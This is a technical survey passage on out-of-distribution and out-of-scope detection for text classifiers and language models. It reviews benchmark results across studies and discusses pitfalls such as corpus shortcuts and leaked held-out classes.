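In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to label film reviews from SST-2, a collection of short passages by professional critics, as positive or negative. The OOD data came from five other collections: posts to online discussion groups on subjects such as motorcycles and space (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), English sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16), and sentence pairs that test whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and SNLI). They used MSP as the OOD score.

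| Classifier | Mean AUROC, five OOD sets | AUROC, 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 54.2% | 17% |
| LSTM (older recurrent network) | 49.3% | 44% |
| Convolutional network | 72.5% | 64% |
| BERT, base | 88.1% | 83% |
| BERT, large | 88.4% | 87% |
| RoBERTa, large | 88.7% | 90% |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more pre-training data. The bag-of-words classifier was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about the film reviews it had learned to classify. The pre-trained transformers did much better, but at a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD texts, BERT large still flagged 30.5% of the reviews on average and RoBERTa flagged 43.0%. (This false-alarm rate is a different quantity from FPR95.)

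The amount of pre-training text does not by itself explain the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or word fragments), while the word vectors in some of the weaker models were trained on about 840 billion.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, extended the test to four ID datasets: SST-2, the longer film reviews in IMDB, 20 Newsgroups, and TREC-10, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. They tested each against the datasets for other tasks. They did not treat SST-2 and IMDB as OOD for each other, because both label reviews as positive or negative.

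Their main proposal was a contrastive loss, which they added to the usual classification loss during fine-tuning. It draws texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For a text with features h_i, the loss is proportional to

mean of ‖h_i − h_p‖² over texts p of the same class + mean of max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²) over texts n of other classes

The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the training batch. If ξ is 4, a positive and a negative review at a squared distance of 3 contribute a penalty of 1, and such a pair at a squared distance of 5 contributes none. Zhou and colleagues expected that if the clusters were tight and well separated, OOD texts would fall outside them.

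| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa large | Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | FPR95 with SST-2 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 94.1% | 35.0% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis distance | 98.5% | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| With contrastive loss | MSP | 93.0% | 33.7% | 49.2% |
| With contrastive loss | Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance produced most of the improvement, lowering mean FPR95 by 28 points without a change in training. The contrastive loss removed most of the remaining errors and hardly affected classification accuracy. But when the OOD texts came from a held-out class of the same dataset, no method reached an AUROC of 80%.

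### Near-perfect detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested OOD detection without fine-tuning. They passed the ID texts through the base version of RoBERTa as released, took one feature vector per text, and measured how far new texts lay from the ID texts. They used Mahalanobis distance, which uses class labels, and nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't need them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with several training objectives. The table shows the results with Mahalanobis distance and, for the fine-tuned model, the ordinary classification loss.

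| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, not fine-tuned | FPR95, not fine-tuned | AUROC, fine-tuned | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 100% | 0% | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100% | 0% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | HuffPost news | 100% | 0% | 95.7% | 23.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 99.0% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 20.6% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 89.3% | 61.8% |
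| HuffPost news, some classes | HuffPost news, other classes | 55.0% | 93.9% | 87.7% | 46.7% |

On three further OOD sets, with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, the original model also had an FPR95 of 0%.

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. In the original model, the means of the 20 newsgroup classes were only about 1.5° apart on average, so the posts formed one tight cluster, well away from the other corpora. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means were about 90° apart. The posts now formed separate clusters, and OOD texts tended to fall between them, closer to the ID data than before.

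Against RTE, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0% to 22.1% in the first epoch and to 28.5% by the tenth, while accuracy on the newsgroup classes rose from 79.1% after the first epoch to 85.8%. MSP improved with training. Its AUROC rose from 75.7% after one epoch to 83.3% after ten, but stayed well below that of Mahalanobis distance.

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. They also tried keeping the network frozen and training only a classifier on top, but this reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A developer with enough compute to run two models could instead classify with the fine-tuned model and detect OOD texts with the original.

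Without fine-tuning, the model's features separated HuffPost news items from newsgroup posts perfectly, but they did not reliably separate one group of HuffPost topics from another. For the test in the last row of the table, Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of HuffPost items by class, putting topics such as sport, travel and food on the OOD side. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing without fine-tuning, and nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 81.6%. Fine-tuning raised their AUROCs to 87.7% and 92.5%, respectively.

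The IMDB result raises a different doubt because IMDB and SST-2 both contain film reviews with the same two labels. A RoBERTa classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on IMDB labelled 91.0% of SST-2 reviews correctly, yet a detector with an FPR95 of 0.4% would reject nearly all of them.

### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021) explain in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* why different scores suit these two kinds of test. They divide the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict its label, and background features, which don't. In a review, "beautifully" is semantic because it suggests a positive label, while "movie" is background. Replacing film reviews with book reviews is a background shift, which is a form of covariate shift. Introducing a new class, such as requests for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking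 system, is a semantic shift.

If the two groups of features are independent and the background doesn't depend on the label, the background cancels out of the class probabilities:

p(label | text) ∝ p(semantic features | label) × p(label)

A pure background shift does not affect the maximum softmax probability (MSP) if the classifier has learned the true probabilities. The density of the whole text depends on both the background features and the features that determine the label, so it changes with the background even when the label is equally clear.

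Arora and colleagues estimated this density with a language model, which assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × [log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | x_1, …, x_(T−1))])

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means a more predictable text, so the OOD score is the inverse of perplexity. The small version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the ID texts, computed perplexity, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa of similar size computed MSP. The table gives some of the results. MNLI, like SNLI and RTE, contains sentence pairs for language inference, and Yelp has reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

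| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP | Classifier accuracy, ID | Classifier accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 76.5% |

Perplexity detected OOD text better than MSP on 11 of 12 pairs of corpora, with MNLI against RTE as the exception. On the HuffPost collection, with the five largest classes as ID and the rest as OOD, MSP did better, scoring 78.9% to perplexity's 60.2%.

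Real datasets often combine both kinds of shift, so Arora and colleagues also varied them separately. To change only the background, they used SST-2 reviews for both the ID and OOD sets. They appended 25 to 200 words to each review, taken from Wikipedia for the ID set and from online comments for the OOD set. As the additions grew longer, the AUROC of perplexity improved more than that of MSP.

To change the semantic features, they began with the 40 most frequent HuffPost classes as ID and moved them to OOD ten at a time. This time MSP was more sensitive to the change. Both results fit the theory, but moving classes also leaves the classifier with fewer labels, which may itself make its confidence more informative.

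A larger RoBERTa model narrowed the gap between MSP and perplexity on a background shift. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned some background features, so the two scores are less strictly divided in practice than in their formulas.

Perplexity can also fail on repetitive text. When the OOD examples were MNLI pairs with "and true is true" appended five times, its AUROC was 19.6%. The repeated words are easy to predict, so they lower the perplexity of the whole text and make it look more familiar than a normal example.

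### Vocabulary and length can give the corpus away

A near-perfect AUROC between two corpora may reflect only surface differences. One check is a logistic regression classifier that Arora and colleagues built to separate ID from OOD texts using only the words in each text, regardless of order. They trained it on 80% of the test data and scored it on the other 20%. Its score shows how well vocabulary alone separates the corpora, but comparing it with the detectors' scores would be unfair because the classifier had seen examples from the OOD corpus.

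A detector that used only word choice had an AUROC of at least 96.7% on all 12 background-shift pairs, and 100% on SST-2 against IMDB. On the HuffPost split its AUROC was only 72.0%, lower than MSP's, even though MSP used no OOD examples. Word choice alone was therefore enough to identify the source of a text almost perfectly, but it was much less useful for detecting new classes within one source.

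Length can also reveal which corpus a text came from. Perplexity averages over tokens, while the total log-probability of a text generally falls as the text gets longer. When Arora and colleagues used the total as the score, with IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, AUROC was close to 0%. IMDB reviews are full paragraphs and SST-2 reviews are one or two sentences, so nearly every ID text scored lower than nearly every OOD text. Reversing the score would give an AUROC close to 100%, and a detector that only counted words would probably do almost as well.

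These checks make the 0% error rates on 20 Newsgroups hard to interpret. Newsgroup posts often have quoted replies and signatures, which film reviews and image captions lack, and a detector might distinguish the posts using little more than these features.

Using cues such as layout can be reasonable. If a company's classifier should handle only newsgroup posts, rejecting everything with a different layout is useful, regardless of what the detector has learned. Arora and colleagues object that inputs meant for a different task are rare in practice, because users usually know what a system is for. Someone using a film-review classifier is more likely to submit a restaurant review than a pair of sentences from a language-inference test.

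Detection is much worse when the two corpora are similar. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) used SST-2 as the ID data and Yelp reviews as the OOD data. With RoBERTa, MSP had an AUROC of 67.1% and an FPR95 of 92.8%. The contrastive method of Zhou and colleagues, with Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR95 of 60.2% on this pair, compared with 0.6% when the OOD data came from datasets for other tasks. These last two figures come from different studies, which used different sizes of RoBERTa and different amounts of training data, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

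Kim and colleagues did better by making artificial OOD texts from the ID ones. They masked the words with the highest attention scores, which are often the words most relevant to the label, until the text lay farther from the class means than ordinary training texts. They then replaced the masks with random words and retrained the model to put the results in an extra class. This raised AUROC on SST-2 against Yelp to 92.8% and lowered FPR95 to 36.8%. Perplexity reached 98.7% on the same pair in the earlier study, so a score that responds to background can easily distinguish the Yelp restaurant reviews.

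It is less clear whether text from another corpus should be flagged. The SST-2 classifier in the earlier study was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on SST-2, so the poor AUROC of MSP is not a defect if the goal is failure detection, and a detector based on perplexity would discard thousands of correct answers. The same detector would be useful to someone compiling statistics on films who needed to exclude restaurant reviews.

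The hardest test in both studies used IMDB reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. No detector in either study had an AUROC above 64%, and even the word classifier reached only 77.5%. Arora and colleagues call this a semantic shift because the edits change the words that predict the label. But an edited review is still positive or negative, so it belongs to a known class and a detector for new classes should accept it.

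### Summaries and translations

A model that generates text does not choose from a short list of classes, and an early mistake can affect everything it writes afterwards. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) describe a summarisation model, trained on BBC articles, that often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". They tested whether OOD scores could detect unfamiliar inputs to text-generating models and predict output quality.

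Their summariser was PEGASUS, a pre-trained transformer that they fine-tuned on BBC articles with short summaries. Their translator was a transformer trained on English–French sentence pairs. Both models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Ren and colleagues averaged the final vectors of the encoder to get one feature vector z for the input, and did the same with the decoder for the output. They then adapted the relative Mahalanobis score:

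Score = −[MD_ID(z) − MD_0(z)]

MD_ID is the squared distance to a Gaussian fitted to the ID texts, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a Gaussian fitted to a broad collection of web text. The second Gaussian is a more plausible stand-in for the unknown p_OOD than the one that the classifier version fits to pooled ID data.

They compared this score with the perplexity of the model's output given its input. A low value means the model assigned high probabilities to the words it wrote, so this perplexity is closer to classifier confidence than to the input perplexity used in the review tests. The table gives the AUROC for the summariser.

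| OOD texts | Output perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis, input | Relative Mahalanobis, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 82.8% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 publications | 66.5% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Informal stories from Reddit | 90.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Casual chats (SAMSum) | 85.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The summariser's confidence was typically higher on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles it had trained on. But people rated its summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles lower, at about 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 for the BBC articles. Its summaries of the Reddit stories averaged 2.3, and those of the chats averaged 1.9.

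The translation results show more directly how OOD detection relates to quality. BLEURT is an automatic metric that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, and higher scores are better.

| Source of the English text | AUROC, relative Mahalanobis on input | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 38.9% | 0.781 |
| News, 2014 test set | 79.8% | 0.731 |
| Held-out ID text | – | 0.674 |
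| Medicine | 84.0% | 0.643 |
| Information technology | 95.9% | 0.588 |
| Film and television subtitles | 96.9% | 0.552 |
| Koran | 95.7% | 0.491 |

No score in the main comparison distinguished the legal text from the ID text much better than chance. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the legal text's distinct words also appeared in the ID training data, the highest share of any test set, which may explain the result. The model translated the legal text better than any other, so accepting it was the right decision for a user who cares about quality. The detector separated the 2014 news set from the ID text fairly well, even though the model translated the news set better than the ID text, as measured by BLEURT.

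### Do OOD scores predict quality?

Ren and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score ranked outputs by quality. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. For summaries, the quality ranking came from human ratings of 100 examples per dataset.

| Score for summaries | BBC articles only | CNN and Daily Mail only | Chats only | Four datasets together |
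|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, perplexity was somewhat informative and the OOD score was almost useless, while the reverse was true among chats. The combined score, which adds each output's percentile ranks on the two measures, did best when the datasets were mixed. With only 100 examples per dataset, the smaller correlations are uncertain.

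For translation, the OOD score correlated only weakly with quality within each domain, with τ between −0.07 and 0.20, compared with 0.22 to 0.39 for perplexity. The OOD score helped mainly by identifying whole domains that the model translated badly. Combining the two scores raised τ over all the data from 0.286 with perplexity alone to 0.361.

A better OOD detector did not always predict summary quality better. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the features of BBC summaries from those of summaries of web text. On the CNN and Daily Mail set, its AUROC was 98.9%, compared with 95.8% for the relative Mahalanobis score. But over the four datasets, its correlation with summary quality (τ) was only 0.213, compared with 0.385 for the Mahalanobis score. The classifier gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to chats, although the summarisation model summarised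 the news much better. The Mahalanobis score placed the news between the BBC articles and the chats.

They then used the scores for selective generation, in which the system withholds the outputs it predicts will be worst. The combined score gave the highest average quality at almost every abstention rate. For summaries, this score removed Reddit stories and chats first, and kept nearly all the news until the system was withholding about 30% of its outputs. For translation, the OOD score alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of its outputs.

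How much adding an OOD score helps depends on the mix of inputs. Three of the four datasets in the human ratings were OOD. A service that received almost only BBC articles would gain little, because the combined score was no better than perplexity on them.

### Large language models

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) uses two versions of the same large language model, one as originally pre-trained and one fine-tuned on the ID texts. The OOD score is a likelihood ratio, or in logarithms

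Score = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pre-trained(x)

The original model is used to estimate p_OOD, on the reasoning that its huge training corpus covers much of the text that might arrive as input. Dividing the fine-tuned model's probability by the original model's should also correct for text that is easy to predict in any context. Suppose a film review has a log-probability of −50 under the fine-tuned model and −60 under the original, while a repetitive text has −20 under both. The fine-tuned model's probability alone ranks the repetitive text as more familiar, but the log ratio ranks the review higher, with a score of 10 against 0.

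Zhang reports that the ratio works on near-OOD and far-OOD text, spam, and questions outside the subject of a specialised question-answering model. The ratio requires no further training if both versions of the model are available, as they are for many open-weight models.

This method draws information from exposure during pre-training, which looks like a leak in other tests. But the developers of most large language models don't disclose their full pre-training corpora, so outsiders can't tell which test texts a model was trained on. SST-2, IMDB and 20 Newsgroups have been public for years and could easily be among them. If the original model has memorised an ID test review, its high probability for that review lowers the ratio and makes the review look less familiar. Memorised OOD texts would be easier to flag for the same reason. Either effect could change a benchmark score without changing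 how the detector handles new text.

Larger models also have little room to improve on the usual cross-corpus tests, as Barkley and colleagues' film-review results showed. Testing with texts written after a model's training ended would avoid memorisation, but a detector could still identify those texts by their new names and topics.

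## Text and document classes held out of training

To build an OOD test from a single labelled dataset, a researcher removes some classes, trains a classifier on the rest and uses the removed classes as the OOD data. The familiar and unfamiliar texts then come from the same corpus, so a detector can't exploit differences between corpora. The texts differ mainly in class, so the test mostly measures how well the detector recognizes semantic shift.

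The table compares splits from two studies. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues split the HuffPost news items and DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia descriptions sorted by type of subject. Balachandran removed one class at a time from 20 Newsgroups and retrained RoBERTa five times for each removed class.

| Dataset | OOD classes | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
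| DBpedia | 10 of 14 | MSP | 88.8% |
| HuffPost | 36 of 41 | MSP | 78.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Guns | Better of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour | 80.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Items for sale | Better of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour | 70.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mac hardware | Better of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour | 57.4% |

The Mac hardware group is probably hard to detect because 20 Newsgroups also has a group about PC hardware, which remains an ID class. Even when ID and OOD classes come from the same source, easy cues can still separate them. The word-choice classifier described earlier reached only 72.0% on HuffPost but 99.6% on DBpedia. An article about a plant has a different vocabulary from one about an athlete, even when both come from Wikipedia.

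### CLINC150: requests outside an assistant's scope

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, object that held-out classes supply only a few coherent groups of OOD inputs, while people ask an assistant for many different things it cannot do. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, which are the actions an assistant supports, such as transferring money or telling a joke. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are out of scope, meaning they match none of the 150 intents.

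Crowd workers wrote all the requests. For the in-scope part, they wrote questions and commands on a given topic as if talking to an assistant. Larson and colleagues grouped these into intents, then collected more examples of each intent by asking workers to rephrase requests or respond to a described situation.

Some of the out-of-scope requests are mistakes by workers who tried to write a request for one of the 150 intents but produced one that fit none of them. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four requests per prompt. Only about 69% of the requests written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew the intents well had to check them.

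Larson and colleagues measure out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope requests that the system catches. They care less about false alarms, because a user whose valid request is rejected can try again, whereas an accepted out-of-scope request gets a wrong response. Fine-tuned BERT classified 96% of in-scope requests correctly, but with a threshold on its top probability it caught only 52% of out-of-scope requests. When they trained "out of scope" as a 151st class, recall was 40% with 100 out-of-scope training examples and 59% with 250.

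Easy outliers, such as Wikipedia sentences, were a poor substitute for realistic ones in training. A separate BERT classifier that only sorted requests into in-scope and out-of-scope caught 47% of out-of-scope requests when it was trained on 1,000 in-scope and 250 out-of-scope requests. It caught 40% when it was trained on all the in-scope requests, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added to the out-of-scope side.

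The 52% recall also reflects how Larson and colleagues set the threshold. They chose the value that scored best on the validation set across all intents, counting out-of-scope as one more intent, and that set had 3,000 in-scope requests but only 100 out-of-scope ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Ren and colleagues reached an AUROC of 97.9% on CLINC150 with fine-tuned BERT and Mahalanobis distance. The best frozen, label-free detector that Barkley and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 90.3%, but its AUPR for the out-of-scope class was 68.3%, compared with about 18% for random guessing.

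### Why F1 scores change with the number of known intents

Many later studies treat 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents as known and the rest as OOD. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) follows this protocol, repeats each experiment five times, and moves all of CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests into the test set.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, use the protocol to test a detector based on a frozen encoder with only 22 million parameters. They split the training examples of each intent into two clusters, because people can phrase the same request in quite different ways. Each cluster has a centre c and a radius r, equal to the average distance of its members from the centre plus a margin. The detector accepts a request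 with features e if

min over clusters of d(e, c) / r ≤ 1

where d is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. The request therefore has to fall inside at least one cluster's boundary.

These studies usually measure F1 for the OOD class, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged requests that are OOD and R is the share of OOD requests that the detector flags. The table gives F1 on StackOverflow, which has 20 classes of programming questions, and Banking77, which has 77 classes of banking customer intents. DA-ADB is an earlier method that learns one boundary per intent. The second column gives the score of a rule that flags every request, calculated as if all classes were equally common.

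| Intents known | Flag everything | StackOverflow, MSP | StackOverflow, DA-ADB | StackOverflow, Xu and colleagues | Banking77, DA-ADB | Banking77, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.7% | 11.7% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 26.9% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 79.9% | 88.2% |
| 75% | 40.0% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 69.4% | 86.5% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in F1 to known and unknown intents overlapping more in meaning as the number of known intents grows. But OOD requests also become rarer, which lowers F1 even if the detector recognises them just as well. The rule that flags everything loses 46 points between the first row and the last, more than twice as much as any detector in the table. With a quarter of the Banking77 intents known, DA-ADB is only about a point better than that rule.

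With 75% of the Banking77 intents known, the new detector's F1 for OOD requests was 17 points higher than DA-ADB's, but its mean F1 on the known intents was lower, at 70.3% compared with 85.9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the part of their system that classifies accepted requests, though rejecting too many valid requests would have the same effect. They also used some examples of unknown intents to set the width of the boundaries, so the detector isn't built from ID data alone.

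### Large language models as feature extractors

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They took the banking and travel requests from CLINC150 and treated half of the intents in each domain as ID and the other half as OOD. Their best detection score overall was cosine similarity, which compares the model's feature vector for a new request with its vectors for ID requests.

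| Model | Banking, AUROC | Banking, FPR95 | Travel, AUROC | Travel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, frozen | 89.1% | 58.7% | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA 13B, frozen | 90.3% | 51.4% | 92.2% | 73.0% |
| LLaMA 30B, frozen | 91.0% | 42.4% | 92.8% | 52.3% |
| LLaMA 65B, frozen | 95.6% | 20.0% | 97.6% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 96.4% | 14.7% | 97.8% | 4.9% |

Every frozen model had an AUROC of about 99% or more when the OOD texts came from other corpora, so the benefit of size was visible only on the held-out intents. Fine-tuning the smallest model to generate the intent's name worked slightly better than using a frozen model nine times as large. Ten examples per intent were enough for an AUROC of 96.8% on the banking requests.

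RoBERTa did much worse on the banking requests even after fine-tuning, scoring 79.3% with cosine similarity and 82.1% with Mahalanobis distance. When "bank balance" was an ID intent and "bill balance" was not, RoBERTa accepted most questions about bills as ID. LLaMA usually rejected them, but it too accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. The average cosine similarity between two banking requests is 0.999 in RoBERTa, compared with 0.55 in LLaMA, so RoBERTa's vectors all point in nearly the same direction. This could explain why cosine similarity works poorly with RoBERTa. It doesn't explain why LLaMA is also far ahead with Mahalanobis distance, at 95.8%, because Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean and rescales each direction. LLaMA's features probably also carry more information about what the requests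 mean.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, study how features change from layer to layer inside Gemma 2, another language model. They extract the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each text, they record the ten strongest features in every layer. They use ID texts to estimate how often one feature follows another in the next layer, and classify a text with many rare transitions as OOD.

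This feature-based method was competitive with Zhang's likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and the original on held-out classes from a news collection and two sets of assistant requests. On CLINC150, it did much worse with the 2-billion-parameter model. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for 150 narrow intents, so many different requests activate the same ones.

### Asking a language model whether a request is in scope

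A language model can also take the list of intents in its prompt and output "out of scope" when none fits. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) does this with three open models, including LLaMA-3 70B, and adds the preceding turns of the conversation to the prompt. This output has no score, so there is no threshold to adjust and AUROC cannot be computed.

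In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with RoBERTa on CLINC150. Claude received only the list of intents, while RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the full training set, including 250 out-of-scope examples.

| Measure | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 89.2% |
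| Out-of-scope recall | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Out-of-scope F1 | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Median time per request | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that Claude is far better at abstaining, but their study doesn't compare the two systems at equal false-alarm rates. The recall and F1 figures imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope requests (3.5%), while RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 11 (0.2%). Rejecting requests more readily would raise RoBERTa's recall too.

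The better choice of system depends on how often users make out-of-scope requests. In the CLINC150 test set, 18% of requests are out of scope. Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 requests and only 100 are out of scope. At the rates above, Claude would catch 86 of them and reject about 350 valid requests, so about one in five of its rejections would be correct. RoBERTa would catch 58 and reject about 24 valid requests. Claude's F1 would be about half of RoBERTa's. An assistant that moves money might still be better off with Claude, which would catch 28 more out-of-scope requests, since a false alarm means that a customer has to repeat a request.

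Prompting has a clearer advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was 0% because it could not output the new labels. Claude scored about 94% on both halves when its prompt listed the relevant intents.

### The leak in the Tobacco documents

When a benchmark uses a held-out class as OOD, that class must be absent from the data used to train the network and fit the detector. Balachandran traced a strange result to a split of Tobacco-3482 that broke this rule. Tobacco-3482 is a set of scanned documents sorted into types such as memo, form and résumé. The classifier was LayoutLMv3, a transformer that processes a page's text, layout and image together.

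The detector switched off 25 random sets of attention heads, the units through which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. It recorded how switching off each set affected a document's features, summarised the effects in 77 numbers, and measured the Mahalanobis distance from those numbers to the ones for the training documents.

When memos were the OOD class, the AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. Simpler detectors on the ordinary features also did badly, at 55.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 63.4% for nearest neighbours. Yet a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups separated memos from the other documents perfectly in all five runs.

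LayoutLMv3 had trained on memos, and the same memos were in the data used to fit the detector, so the detector correctly rated new memos as familiar. This counted as a failure on the benchmark. A typical training class would have an AUROC of around 50% if it were treated as out-of-distribution. The AUROC for memos was lower, presumably because they lay closer to the centre of the training data than most documents.

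Balachandran first kept the network and detector unchanged and replaced the memos with advertisements, which had not been used to train the network or fit the detector. AUROC rose to 93.6%. For a stricter correction, Balachandran deleted all memos from the training data, retrained LayoutLMv3 and refitted the detector, which gave 91.1% on memos. Repeating this procedure with other classes gave 88.8% for résumés, 89.1% for forms and 81.8% for scientific documents. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached 93.7% on memos after retraining, so switching off attention heads had no benefit there.

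The 20 Newsgroups scores given earlier come from repeating the retraining procedure with RoBERTa. None is below chance, but Balachandran reports no newsgroup score for a model trained with the OOD class included, so the repetition doesn't reproduce the jump from 32.6% to 91.1%. The faulty Tobacco split appears to come from Balachandran's earlier audit of the method. The paper that introduced the method correctly kept its OOD class out of training.

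### A test for leaked classes

Balachandran turned the contradiction into a diagnostic that flags a split if a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples has an AUROC of at least 95%, while the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours stays below 65%. Training a network on a class makes that class easy to separate with labels, but a detector fitted to the same class will score it as in-distribution. A new class that is merely hard to detect should usually be harder to separate with labels too. For the Mac hardware newsgroup, the classifier's AUROC was 91.0% and the better detector's was 57.4%, so the diagnostic did not flag it.

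The validation used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Balachandran created 20 leaks by leaving the supposed OOD classes in the detector's data, and the diagnostic flagged 18 of them. It also correctly passed 31 of 32 clean settings. Twenty of the clean settings used the same networks and classes as the leaks, with the OOD classes removed only from the detector's data. Removing them raised the better detector's AUROC from between 25% and 78% to between 81% and 100%, which is strong evidence that the detector's own data caused the collapse.

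The diagnostic missed two leaks, one with each architecture, and both involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat". Its one false alarm was CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, where the two figures, 95.3% and 63.5%, were barely inside the limits. The training data contained no CIFAR-10 images, which fits Balachandran's explanation that the pair is simply hard. With the ViT, the better detector reached 91.9% on the same pair, and the diagnostic did not flag it.

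The audit of 24 standard image pairs flagged only that pair, but this is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Twelve of the 24 had already served as clean settings in the validation. The other pairs also took their OOD images from separate datasets, which makes this kind of leak very unlikely. The audit therefore mainly tests for false alarms and doesn't measure how common such leaks are in published work.

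The diagnostic was also unreliable on the case that inspired it. With LayoutLMv3's ordinary features, it flagged the leaked memos in only two of five runs. It flagged them consistently only with the 77 numbers from the head-switching detector. Balachandran is the study's sole author, and all 52 validation settings come from four networks, so the figures of 18 out of 20 and 31 out of 32 need confirmation on other models, and removing the class and retraining is still the most reliable check.

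### When a held-out class overlaps the others

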